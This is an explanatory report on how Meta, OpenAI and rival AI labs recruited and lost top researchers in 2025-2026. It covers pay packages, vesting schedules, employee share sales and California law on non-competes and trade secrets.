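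But the veterans' exits may have hurt Meta more than the spokesperson suggested. According to the National CIO Review, Bert Maher left for Anthropic after twelve years at Meta, where he had worked on PyTorch and on Triton, a programming language for GPU code. Tony Liu, who managed teams working on GPU systems for training models, left after more than eight years. Chaya Nayak, a director of product management for generative AI, went to OpenAI. New recruits need time to learn systems that people like Maher and Liu already knew.

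Size explains the new recruits' exits less well, since none of them had been at Meta for years and the group was small. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* counted at least 16 scientists and engineers whom Meta had hired from other AI companies, and the number kept growing. If Meta had 50 recruits and the same 10% annual turnover, it would expect to lose about one of them over two months. It lost one or two, depending on whether Verma counts. That is too few to show that anything was wrong, though two months is also too short to establish that retention was good.

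The Decoder called Arnold's distinction between TBD Lab and the rest of MSL "PR hair-splitting". The distinction is useful for Agarwal and the veterans, because Meta hadn't hired them in the summer's recruiting drive. It is less fair in Verma's case, because if Meta had hired him for TBD Lab, the lab lost him whether or not he ever started work.

### Shengjia Zhao

Zhao had worked at OpenAI since 2022. He helped build the first training pipeline for ChatGPT, the main training methods for GPT-4 and the "o" series of reasoning models, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT and reasoning model expert becomes Chief Scientist at Meta’s Superintelligence Labs*. Gurman and Wagner (2025) reported in *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team* that Meta signed him and three OpenAI colleagues on 27 June 2025.

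Within days of joining Meta, Zhao threatened to quit and signed the employment paperwork to return to OpenAI, according to four unnamed people cited by the Financial Times. Zuckerberg named him chief scientist on 25 July, four weeks after Zhao signed with Meta. No report gives Zhao's reason for wanting to go back.

It is unclear whether the threat got Zhao the title. The Decoder writes that Meta "responded" by giving it to him, but TipRanks, summarizing the same article, says only that the appointment came shortly afterwards. Zuckerberg gave a different account when he announced it. *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* (Wagner, 2025) quotes him as saying that Zhao had co-founded the lab and been "our lead scientist from day one", and that Meta was now formalizing his role. When the Financial Times story came out, Meta spokesperson Andy Stone likewise said that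 Zhao had been a leader from the start.

Zuckerberg's memo of 30 June doesn't fit this account well, because it presented Zhao only as one of the eleven new researchers. But Meta had been looking for a chief scientist for months, as Wagner reports, so it didn't invent the job to keep Zhao.

Both accounts could be partly true. Zhao may already have been doing much of the job informally and insisted that Meta make it official. In that case, his threat affected when he got the title and perhaps how much power came with it. This is consistent with Stone's statement, since Zhao could have been a leader from his first day and still have nearly left that week.

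### What the title gave him

Zhao's pay isn't public. Wired reported that none of the recruits from OpenAI got the $300 million offer, but his pay could still be very high. He had already agreed to it when he reportedly tried to leave. Meta may have then offered him more money, but the only reported change was to his position.

Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that in this position Zhao would "set the research agenda and scientific direction for our new lab" and work directly with him and Wang, according to Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg details Meta's superintelligence plans* (2025). In a lab that trains large models, the research agenda largely determines which ideas get computing time. Even a very highly paid researcher without that authority can wait months for the chips to test a good idea.

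OpenAI would have found this hard to match. It already had a chief scientist, and Zhao had been one of more than 20 "foundational researchers" on o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI could raise his pay or give him a team, but it was unlikely to put him in charge of all its research.

But Zhao's authority at Meta had limits. The Decoder wrote that he would report to Zuckerberg, while Wagner says he would report to Wang. Wagner is probably right about the formal arrangement, since Wang ran the division, and this is consistent with Zuckerberg's statement that Zhao would work directly with both of them. From August, Wang also led TBD Lab, so Zhao was setting the scientific direction of a lab that Wang managed.

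The Financial Times reported that Zuckerberg and Wang disagreed about pace, with Zuckerberg pushing to move faster. Meta called this "manufactured tension without basis in fact". If the report was correct, Zhao's freedom to set the agenda would have depended partly on whether the two men above him agreed.

Zhao's title gave him a say in the models Meta cared about most. Without that, it would probably have meant little. Yann LeCun, who also reported to Wang, kept the title of chief scientist at FAIR that summer but had little influence over those models.

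Meta's strategy gave Zhao a strong bargaining position. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) describes an April 2025 memo in which Wang advised Zuckerberg that he didn't need many people and that "talent density" mattered most. A company that follows this advice depends heavily on each person it hires. Losing Zhao within days of announcing the lab would also have been embarrassing and might have made it harder to recruit others.

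Some researchers cared about more than money. People in the industry told Field that some candidates turned down TBD Lab because they preferred to work somewhere that matched their values, for example on AI safety. Zhao's case, if the Financial Times is right, suggests that control over the research can matter too.

Meta could offer large packages to dozens of people, but it could put only one of them in charge of the lab's research, so it couldn't have used the same job to keep Knight. Promoting someone who has threatened to quit may also encourage colleagues who hear about it to make the same threat.

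When he took the job, Zhao said he was "very excited", according to LatestLY's *Mark Zuckerberg Appoints Former OpenAI Researcher Shengjia Zhao*. He was still a leading figure in Meta's AI hierarchy in May 2026, when the notes to Core Memory's podcast interview with Wang, *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck*, named him alongside Friedman and Gross. By then he had stayed at least three months longer than Pang. The promotion may have kept him there, but if his contract followed Meta's usual terms, he was also receiving an instalment of stock every quarter.

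## Andrew Tulloch and Jiahui Yu

Andrew Tulloch and Jiahui Yu, two of Meta's most sought-after recruits, left in the late summer of 2026. Tulloch had stayed about eleven months and Yu about fourteen, compared with seven for Pang. Tulloch is best known for turning down an offer reportedly worth up to $1.5 billion. Yu's team built Meta's multimodal models, which work with images, sound and video as well as text. Both men announced their exits within weeks of a product launch, so they may have been waiting for it.

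### The offer Tulloch refused

Tulloch, an Australian, spent 11 years at Facebook and became a distinguished engineer, one of its highest technical ranks. OpenAI first tried to hire him in 2016, according to *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* (Jin and Hagey, 2025) in The Wall Street Journal. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, wrote to Elon Musk that Tulloch was "very close to saying yes" but worried about the pay cut. Facebook paid him $800,000 a year, while OpenAI offered new recruits a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus. He stayed at Facebook until 2023, then joined OpenAI. He went on to co-found Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

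In 2025 Zuckerberg offered to buy Thinking Machines. Murati refused, and in the following weeks Zuckerberg approached more than a dozen of her roughly 50 employees. He wanted Tulloch most, and he and Wang messaged him repeatedly. People familiar with the matter told Jin and Hagey that Meta offered Tulloch up to $1.5 billion, spread over at least six years. Tulloch said no, and none of his colleagues left for Meta at that point.

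The $1.5 billion was a maximum, which Tulloch would have received only if he earned top bonuses and Meta's shares did extraordinarily well. The article also calls the offer a "billion-dollar package", but doesn't give the stock's value at the share price of the time, which could have been much lower. If the package was all stock and the shares were worth, on average, twice the starting price when they vested, a maximum of $1.5 billion would mean an initial grant of $750 million. At three times the starting price, the grant would have been $500 million. Meta's share price fell by about a fifth between mid-August 2025 and early July 2026, so someone who had accepted the offer would not have been on course for the maximum.

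Later articles often shorten "at least six years" to "six years", which affects comparisons with other packages. The maximum is $250 million a year if spread evenly over six years, but less than $190 million over eight.

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone called this account "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said that what a recruit earned would depend on the stock rising, but he gave no alternative figure. The Journal's figure already assumed a large rise in the stock, so his point hardly contradicts it. His point also doesn't fit ordinary restricted stock units, which are still worth something after the price falls. Stone may have meant that much of the offer was tied to share-price targets, or he may have been speaking loosely.

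He also said Meta was not interested in acquiring Thinking Machines. That conflicts with the Journal's account, unless Meta had lost interest by August. Meta very probably made Tulloch an enormous offer, but its value is uncertain by hundreds of millions of dollars.

Jin and Hagey don't quote Tulloch on why he refused. They describe researchers' loyalty to particular leaders, and more than 20 of Murati's former OpenAI colleagues had followed her to the startup. Tulloch also had a financial reason to stay. As a co-founder, he presumably owned a good part of a company that had just raised $2 billion, so he could expect to become very rich without Meta if it succeeded.

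### Eleven months at Meta

Tulloch changed his mind within a few months. He told colleagues on a Friday in October 2025 that he was leaving for Meta, according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*. Reuters reported that a Thinking Machines spokesperson confirmed his departure to the Journal, saying he had "decided to pursue a different path for personal reasons".

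The terms Tulloch accepted are not public. NewsNation's *Meta hires AI researcher after earlier $1.5B offer was rejected, disputed* cites the Journal as saying it was unclear whether they resembled the earlier offer. Meta may have offered more after he refused, or he may have accepted less because he now wanted to leave Thinking Machines.

Some outlets have since confused the offer he refused with the one he accepted. Calcalist's *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit* first says Meta hired him with the $1.5 billion package, but later says he had turned it down. ynet's *Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI shaken by billion-dollar pay, exits and fears* makes the same mistake.

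Tulloch worked in TBD Lab, but there is no detailed public account of what he did there. On his website he wrote only that he was "working on superintelligence". He also wrote that he had helped train GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the reasoning model o3 at OpenAI, which suggests that he helped train large models at TBD Lab too.

Tulloch told his colleagues at Meta on Wednesday 9 September 2026 that he was leaving. Albergotti (2026) broke the news in Semafor with *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, citing one person briefed on the matter. By this account, he had delayed his departure until Meta launched its Muse assistant, which it had done the day before. Tulloch gave no reason for leaving, and Meta declined to comment.

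Even if Tulloch had joined on the disputed terms of the earlier offer, he would have left with only a small part of the $1.5 billion. If the whole sum was stock vesting quarterly over six years, it would have come in 24 instalments. Having joined in October, he would probably have missed the November vesting date, as Powell McCormick missed the February one after joining in January. He would have received three instalments by September, or an eighth of the total. That is about $188 million at the maximum value, and much less without the rise in the share price that the maximum depended on.

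### The report that he joined Anthropic

Tulloch didn't tell his colleagues where he was going, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's first article on his exit. On Thursday the Journal reported that he was joining Anthropic, again citing people familiar with the situation. TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving* noted that neither company had confirmed this and that his website still listed him at TBD Lab. The website is weak evidence against the report, because he had resigned only the day before and might not have updated it yet.

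InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026), published on Friday, says that he will work at Anthropic on performance and inference, which means making training more efficient and improving how finished models process users' requests. That would be close to Pang's specialty. But InternetUA took the story from another Ukrainian site and doesn't give a source for this detail, so it may have come from the same people who spoke to the Journal.

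The move to Anthropic is therefore likely but unconfirmed. The Journal was right about Tulloch's move to Meta a year earlier, and no outlet has contradicted it this time. ynet reports two circulating explanations, that he was joining Anthropic or that he planned to start his own company, but it names nobody who supports the second.

Pay could have been decisive even if Tulloch did choose Anthropic. According to ynet, some observers think otherwise because Anthropic has less money than Meta. But a company doesn't have to be richer than Meta to outbid it for one person, and TNW had reported in August that Anthropic paid the highest salaries in the industry. Tulloch's own history is mixed evidence. In 2016 he hesitated over a pay cut and stayed at Facebook, but in 2025 he turned down what was probably one of the largest offers any engineer has received.

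### Jiahui Yu

Yu was one of the eleven researchers named in Zuckerberg's memo of 30 June 2025. He had co-led the multimodal group for Gemini at Google before moving to OpenAI in 2023, where he led perception research for GPT-4o and was a research lead on o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. This career history comes from *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news site 智东西 that draws partly on Yu's own website.

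The same article says that Yu joined Meta in June 2025 and set up TBD Lab with Zuckerberg and Wang. Zuckerberg has also described Zhao as a co-founder of the lab, so several of the first recruits may have a claim to that title. Yu's team worked on Muse Spark, the lab's first model, then on a voice mode and the Muse Image and Muse Video generators. This was a broader job than improving one product, because Muse Spark handled images from the start.

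Yu's pay is unknown, although the headline in 智东西 says that Zuckerberg spent "700 million" to hire him, which is roughly Altman's $100 million converted to yuan. The article cites nobody who knew Yu's contract, and infers from his importance to the lab that he was very likely one of the people who got $100 million. It also misattributes Bosworth's remarks on Meta's offers to Andy Stone, so it isn't a careful source on pay.

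*Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* counted ten recruits from OpenAI, none of whom Meta offered $300 million, so Yu presumably got less than that. 智东西 gives a yearly range of $186,000 to $3.2 million for AI engineers at Meta, and four years at the top of that range would come to $12.8 million. Yu was probably paid more than that, given his seniority and how hard Meta was competing for people at the time, but $100 million is a guess.

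Yu announced on X that he was leaving to found a company, and the news broke on 14 August 2026, Beijing time. He wrote that he had gradually come to see something few people were exploring as vital to humanity's future, and that he wanted to give it all his energy, but he didn't say what it was. He also praised his team and called his time at Meta rewarding, and several Meta colleagues wished him well in the replies.

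Based on other people's moves from Meta to OpenAI, 智东西 concluded that Zuckerberg's strategy of using enormous pay to keep people was failing. Yu's departure supports that only to a limited extent, because he didn't leave for a rival. Meta can try to match a rival's better offer, but it can't easily give a researcher his own company. Still, Yu's friendly post doesn't rule out that he was also unhappy with his pay or position.

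### A launch, a vesting date or chance

Both exits came soon after a launch, but they also came near 15 August, one of the four dates a year on which Meta's stock grants usually vest:

| | Tulloch | Yu |
|---|---|---|
| Exit announced | 9 September 2026 | 14 August 2026 |
| Latest Muse launch before it | 8 September, one day earlier | Early July, about six weeks earlier |
| Nearest usual vesting date | 15 August, 25 days earlier | 15 August, one day later |
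| Time at Meta | About 11 months | About 14 months |
| Public reason for leaving | None | To found a company |

There is a good case that Tulloch timed his exit to follow a launch. Meta had three main Muse launches between April and September 2026, so a random day in those five months had about a 4% chance of being a launch day or the day after. More importantly, Albergotti's source said directly that Tulloch had waited. That is a single unnamed source, and the story suits both sides because it makes Tulloch look conscientious and his exit look orderly. Still, no other account explains the date better.

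If he did wait, he had decided to leave before September, and Meta's hold on him was weaker than eleven months suggests. It's also unclear why he would have waited. He may have wanted to see his work released, or Meta may have asked him to stay until the launch to avoid bad publicity. His contract could also have paid him when the product shipped, in which case waiting for the launch would have meant waiting for the money, though no report mentions such a condition.

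Meta's usual vesting schedule explains Tulloch's date less well. He left 25 days after a vesting date, but more than a quarter of all days fall that soon after one of the four vesting dates, so the timing is weak evidence that he waited for his stock. If he had a signing bonus on Meta's ordinary terms, he also left about a month too early to keep all of it. If he had planned his exit around money, he would probably have waited until October for the bonus, or until 15 November for another instalment of stock.

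Yu's case shows the reverse pattern. A six-week gap after a launch is unremarkable, because more than half the days between the April and September launches fell within six weeks of the previous launch. Having finished a set of products he was proud of may have made leaving easier, but nobody has reported that he delayed his exit for them.

The vesting date is a closer match. A randomly timed announcement would have about a 3% chance of falling within a day of one of the year's four vesting dates. If Yu had Meta's usual schedule and stayed on the payroll for at least another day, he would have received another instalment of stock, worth $6.25 million if his grant was $100 million over four years. He had also passed his first anniversary, so he would have owed nothing back on an ordinary signing bonus.

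However, neither Yu's vesting schedule nor his last day at Meta is public. Meta's contracts for its most expensive recruits reportedly differed from its usual ones, and some may have paid out much more in the first year. The probability of finding a close match by luck is also higher than 3%, because there are two people and two kinds of date to compare. And even if Yu chose the week because of his stock, that wouldn't explain why he wanted to start a company.

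The evidence supports a launch as the reason Tulloch left when he did, while a vesting date or chance could explain the timing of Yu's exit. It doesn't support a general rule that researchers leave Meta once they have delivered something. Pang left seven weeks before the first Muse model came out, but within days of the February vesting date. Pengchuan Zhang, a Meta research scientist, announced on 24 February, nine days after that vesting date, that he was joining OpenAI to work on robotics and world models, which predict how an environment will change.

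The day before Tulloch announced his exit, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest at how AI companies were handling the risks of their technology. ynet reports that Coxon gave up shares and options due to vest two months later.

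## How OpenAI keeps researchers, and whom it lost to Meta

In the summer of 2025, months before it hired Pang, OpenAI was losing researchers to Meta. Zuckerberg recruited more than 20 of its staff, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2026) reposted as *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Tech Startup In History*. OpenAI responded with bonuses, easier terms for new recruits and larger share sales, but at least four more of its people went to Meta in 2026.

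### The $1.5 million average

The Journal's article is also the source of the best-known figure about OpenAI's pay, an average of about $1.5 million in stock per employee in 2025. The figure is a projection, because the reporters took it from financial data that OpenAI had shown investors that summer. Fortune (2026) later presented it as the actual result. OpenAI declined to comment.

OpenAI expected its stock-based pay to total about $6 billion, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Scraps Vesting Cliff for New Hires to Retain AI Talent*. That averages $1.5 million per employee for a staff of roughly 4,000. The company was growing fast, however, and had about 3,000 people in August 2025, according to other reports. With that headcount, the average would be $2 million.

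The average is a poor guide to what a typical employee gets. If 100 top researchers received $20 million each, for example, they would account for $2 billion of the total, and the other 3,900 employees would average about $1 million.

The Journal used inflation-adjusted data from the research firm Equilar to compare OpenAI with 18 large tech companies in the year before each went public. OpenAI's average stock pay per employee was 34 times theirs, which puts theirs at about $44,000, and more than seven times what Google paid in 2003. OpenAI's stock pay was set to equal 46% of its revenue, compared with 14.6% for Google and 5.9% for Facebook before they went public, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*.

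For OpenAI's shareholders, though, it is more useful to compare stock pay with the company's value than with its revenue. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, and the $6 billion in stock pay is 1.2% of that. Dilution of 1.2% a year seems modest, although the Journal wrote that the stock awards were diluting existing shareholders "at a rapid clip". The rate may increase, since OpenAI told investors that it expected stock pay to rise by about $3 billion every year through 2030, which would bring it to roughly $21 billion.

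### The bonuses of August 2025

In August 2025, the day before GPT-5's expected launch, Altman announced a "special one-time award" to staff on Slack, citing "movement in the market" for AI talent. TechBriefly (2025) reported that about 1,000 researchers and software engineers qualified, all from the applied engineering, scaling and safety groups. Top researchers were to get several million dollars each, and engineers hundreds of thousands on average. They could choose stock, cash or both. Altman also planned further pay increases, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Announces Quarterly Bonuses To 1,000 Employees Amid GPT-5 Rollout*.

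OpenAI split the award into quarterly payments over two years, which gave people a reason to stay. A researcher with a $4 million award would get $500,000 a quarter and presumably lose half the money by leaving after a year.

The total cost isn't public. It would be $500 million if the average were $500,000 per person, which is two and a half times the reported value of Pang's package at Meta. A few million dollars could not match a $100 million offer, but Meta made very few of those. Most of the 1,000 people were more likely to get ordinary offers from rivals, and an extra few hundred thousand dollars might matter to them.

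### The end of the cliff

OpenAI shortened its vesting cliff from 12 months, the industry standard, to six in April 2025 and abolished it in December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). The headline is misleading because OpenAI ended only the initial wait, and the stock still vests gradually.

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff that the change would encourage new employees to take risks. Nusca (2025) explained in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* that they would no longer have to fear being dismissed before they received their first stock. Carta, which manages startups' stock plans, gives a more commercial reason in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, arguing that OpenAI must consider missing out on a top recruit a bigger risk than having one leave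 after six months with a lot of money.

Carta's explanation is more convincing. Meta's ordinary stock grants have no vesting cliff, and Elon Musk's xAI had loosened its vesting rule that summer, so an OpenAI offer carried a risk that those rivals' offers did not.

The change should make it harder for OpenAI to retain people, although Particle.news presents it as a way to keep them. Carta points out that startups have used cliffs for decades to stop new employees from leaving. Suppose a recruit has $12 million in stock that vests monthly over four years, and leaves after seven months. Under the old 12-month rule, the recruit gets nothing. With a six-month cliff or none at all, the recruit keeps $1.75 million. OpenAI made it easier to recruit someone like Pang, but that person would also lose less money by quitting early.

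### How staff sell their shares

While OpenAI remains private, its employees mostly sell their shares in tender offers, where the company invites them to sell at a fixed price and often limits how much each person can sell. Some also find buyers on their own, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026).

OpenAI has held three large sales since late 2024:

| Date | Buyer | Total sold | Price or company valuation | Limit per person |
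|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | SoftBank | About $1.5 billion | $210 a share | $10 million |
| October 2025 | Thrive Capital, SoftBank and other investors | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | $30 million |
| August 2026 | OpenAI itself | About $7 billion | $852 billion | Unclear |

About 400 current and former employees could take part in the first sale, according to *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024). The buyers in the second sale also included Dragoneer, MGX and T. Rowe Price, according to *OpenAI Valuation Reaches $500 Billion, Topping Musk’s SpaceX* (Bloomberg Law, 2025).

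More than 600 people sold OpenAI shares in October 2025, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to the news site Parameter. Those 75 received about $2.25 billion, a third of the total, and the others averaged about $8 million. But 600 people would be only 15% of a staff of 4,000, and some of the sellers had already left the company.

OpenAI had allowed stock sales of more than $10 billion. Fortune (2025) suggested that employees may have sold less than that because they were confident in the company's future. That is possible, but the low total is weak evidence of loyalty, because the 75 people who sold as much as they were allowed may have wanted to sell more, and newer employees had little vested stock to sell.

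In August 2026 OpenAI bought employees' shares with its own money instead of finding outside investors, as CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* also reports. Paying people in stock normally takes no cash, but buying the stock back does. OpenAI spent $7 billion, more than all the stock pay it had projected for 2025. It could afford this because it had raised $122 billion in March.

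Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026) argues that such sales have become a form of pay. Augment runs a market for private companies' shares, so it benefits if people believe this, but the argument is reasonable because stock is worth more to a recruit who expects to be able to sell it within a year or so. Anthropic and the payments company Stripe also held sales in early 2026, so recruits can expect the same from several of OpenAI's rivals.

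It is less clear that the sales keep anyone at OpenAI. Someone who has just received $30 million needs the next instalment less and can more easily afford to start a company or take a pay cut. Former employees took part in all three sales, so people who leave don't necessarily lose the chance to sell stock they have already earned. Only unvested stock gives employees a financial reason to stay.

### OpenAI stock or Meta stock?

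Meta's listed shares are easier to sell, which by itself makes a dollar of Meta stock worth more than a dollar of OpenAI stock. OpenAI's advantage is growth, as its valuation rose 70%, from $500 billion in October 2025 to $852 billion in March 2026. Its shares probably rose less, because valuations after a funding round usually include the new money. Without that money, the existing shares would have been worth about $730 billion, or 46% more than in October. Meta's shares lost about 10% during Pang's time there.

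These changes made OpenAI's researchers more expensive to poach and Meta's cheaper, because a rival has to pay to replace the unvested stock a researcher gives up by leaving. Unvested OpenAI stock worth $9 million in October 2025 would have been worth about $13 million in March 2026. Unvested Meta stock worth $9 million in July 2025 would have fallen to about $8.1 million by February 2026.

This works only for people who received their stock before the price rose. OpenAI used its March valuation of $852 billion again in August, so a recruit whose grant reflected that valuation had gained nothing by then. In September, OpenAI sought a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion but lowered its target to $1.25 trillion after investors showed less interest than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Even the lower target would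 be a large gain on the March valuation, but OpenAI hadn't yet completed the deal.

A stock market listing would remove most of the difference between the two kinds of stock. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026, CBS News reported in *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. It originally aimed to list that year. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff it would list in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. Altman then said the company wouldn't rush, Estrada (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*. By December OpenAI was planning to list in the first half of 2027. Companies usually bar employees from selling for about six months after a listing, so most of OpenAI's staff may not be able to sell freely until late 2027.

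### Luke Metz and Barret Zoph

Luke Metz and Barret Zoph each left OpenAI in August 2026 after about seven months, roughly as long as Pang stayed at Meta. They had also left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, where Zoph became chief technology officer. They returned to OpenAI in January 2026 with a colleague, Sam Schoenholz. Zoph had fallen out with Murati, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026).

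A rising valuation may do little to keep people at a company. Investors valued Thinking Machines at about $12 billion in July 2025, and by the end of the year it was discussing a new round at a $50 billion valuation, according to Fortune (2026). It still lost Tulloch, then Metz, Zoph, Schoenholz and two others.

On 24 August, Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that Metz was joining MSL and would report to Wang. One unnamed source confirmed this to her. According to The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back*, Meta was Metz's third leading AI lab in eight months.

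Three days later, 凤凰网 reported that Google had appointed Zoph a vice president of research. A Google spokesperson said he would bring his expertise in reinforcement learning and post-training to the team behind Gemini. It was a return for Zoph as well, since he had worked at Google Brain from 2016 until he first joined OpenAI in 2022. (The article also says that he left Google in 2024, but the company he left that year was OpenAI.)

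If Metz and Zoph had OpenAI's ordinary terms, the original 12-month cliff would have cost them all the stock they received on their return. Because OpenAI had dropped the cliff, they could leave with about seven months' worth. That may not have influenced either of them, because Meta and Google could easily have compensated them for the loss, but the cliff would have made hiring them more expensive.

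In June, OpenAI also hired Noam Shazeer, a Google vice president of engineering who co-led the Gemini models, to research new ways of building models, according to Chang (2026) in *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI*. OpenAI's leadership confirmed the hire publicly. Google lost John Jumper, known for the protein-structure model AlphaFold, to Anthropic the same week, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*.

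### The data center team

In 2026, OpenAI lost several of the people in charge of its data centers, three of them to Meta. On 9 April, Gardizy reported in *OpenAI Stargate Leaders Depart in Latest Shakeup to Data Center Strategy* that Peter Hoeschele had left and that Shamez Hemani and Anuj Saharan had left or soon would. Hoeschele had helped start Stargate, Hemani worked on computing strategy and business development, and Saharan was another leader in the computing organization. A day later, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that all three were joining Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026).

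The work may explain these moves better than pay does. OpenAI was moving toward renting more of its capacity that spring, while Meta Compute was planning to build, so anyone who wanted to work on very large data centers had good reason to prefer Meta.

Chris Malone, the head of data centers, also left in August after 17 months. OpenAI confirmed his departure and had already divided up his job, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms its data centre chief left as it pivots to leasing*. The company may therefore not have tried very hard to keep him. Malone had come from Meta after nearly five years there. Keith Heyde, the infrastructure chief he had worked with, had left OpenAI earlier in the year, as Oladimeji (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Head Of Data Centers Chris Malone Departs Amid Leadership Changes*.

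In October Sachin Katti gave up his role leading compute and became an adviser. Uday Ruddarraju took over the compute and data center units, according to *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* (Constantin, 2026). In August, TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* had already described an exodus of executives. That was fair for the data center team, at least, since most of the people who had led Stargate's early construction left the company or changed jobs within it between the spring and October.

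### Does OpenAI keep people longer than Meta?

The reported moves between the two companies don't suggest that OpenAI has the stronger hold:

| Period | OpenAI to Meta | Meta to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | More than 20 people, including Shengjia Zhao, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi and Hongyu Ren | Ethan Knight, Chaya Nayak and possibly Avi Verma |
| February 2026 | | Ruoming Pang and Pengchuan Zhang |
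| April 2026 | Peter Hoeschele, Shamez Hemani and Anuj Saharan | |
| August 2026 | Luke Metz | |

Meta gained more people than it lost in these cases, mostly because of its recruiting drive in the summer of 2025. But the press rarely reports the moves of ordinary engineers, and many people have gone from Meta to OpenAI. The Information counted about 630 former Meta employees at OpenAI, though some may have left Meta years ago or worked elsewhere in between.

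The 20 or so people whom Meta hired in 2025 were less than 1% of OpenAI's staff, so they barely affected its overall turnover. Their departures still mattered because Zhao and Yu had helped build some of OpenAI's most important models, and a company can't quickly replace such people by hiring more engineers.

The employees with the most to lose financially by leaving OpenAI are probably those who joined shortly before its valuation soared and still have much of their stock unvested. The earliest employees have gained even more, but much of their stock has vested, so they would keep it if they left. The newest recruits' stock is all unvested but hasn't risen much yet.

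OpenAI seems no better than Meta at keeping its newest recruits. Despite a rising valuation and some of the best models in the world, it lost Metz and Zoph about as quickly as Meta lost Pang. Part of the reason may be that both companies recruit researchers who left another lab for a better offer, and who are probably more willing than most to do it again. Metz had already done so twice when Meta hired him.

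## What the law lets a departing researcher take

Chang Liu, a hardware engineer, left Apple on 22 January 2026 and started at OpenAI five days later, according to Sina Tech's *「兄弟，法庭见！」OpenAI反诉苹果窃密* (2026). In most US states, Apple could have had him sign a non-compete agreement, a promise not to work for a competitor for perhaps a year after leaving. Courts in California, where Apple, Meta and OpenAI have their headquarters, don't enforce these agreements against ordinary employees. Apple is now suing Liu over files rather than his choice of employer.

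### What an employer can still enforce

A California statute from 1872 voids any contract that stops a person from practicing a lawful profession, trade or business. The main exceptions are for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. Meta can therefore enforce a non-compete against a founder who sells it a startup, but not against an engineer who takes a job there. Since 2024, state law has also forbidden employers to try to enforce void non-competes signed outside California. In Britain, by contrast, Google DeepMind has paid some researchers to stay idle for up to a year before joining a rival, Business Insider reported in 2025.

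California's rule is less certain to have covered Pang when he left Apple, because Apple had let him work from New York, where courts have traditionally enforced reasonable non-competes. But there are no reports that he had signed one.

A California employer can still hold people to a confidentiality agreement, even for information that doesn't qualify as a trade secret. Apple's agreement, quoted in the company's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026), bars staff from using or disclosing proprietary information "during or after employment" without written consent, and from taking documents when they leave. However, California courts have refused to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that they would keep someone out of their field.

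Employers can also reclaim some signing bonuses, though a new state law limits this for contracts made since 1 January 2026. The amount owed must shrink as the employee works through the agreed period, which can't exceed two years, and the employer can't charge interest. The employer must also offer to pay the bonus at the end of the period instead, with nothing to repay. These limits didn't cover Pang's contract with Meta, which was older.

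### Files, skill and memory

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't easily find it out by legitimate means, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It is illegal to acquire a trade secret by theft or a similar method, or to use or disclose one while knowing that it came from someone who had a duty to protect it. It is legal to work out the same information independently or by taking apart a product bought in a shop.

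The act also doesn't let a court bar someone from taking a job. A court can put conditions on the job, but it needs evidence that the person is likely to misuse secrets, not just that he or she knows them.

Suppose an engineer trains language models at one company for three years and then moves to another. Her old team ran hundreds of expensive experiments to find its secret mix of training data, which was 38% web pages, 22% code, and smaller shares of books and scientific papers.

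| What she brings | Can she use it in her new job? |
|---|---|
| Skill at finding out why a training run failed | Yes |
| A method from a published paper | Yes, unless a patent covers it |
| A file with the data mix, sent to her personal email | No |
| The same percentages, from memory | Probably not |
| The knowledge that a certain design failed in a secret test | Disputed |

The percentages are still secret even though she memorized them, but her old employer would find it harder to prove that she used them. The failed design is a harder case. Apple, for example, claims that its "negative know-how", the knowledge of which approaches its engineers have tried and rejected, is a trade secret. If the engineer's new colleagues propose the design that failed, she can hardly forget what she knows, and advising against it could count as using the secret. If a court applied this strictly, a large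 part of anyone's experience would belong to a former employer.

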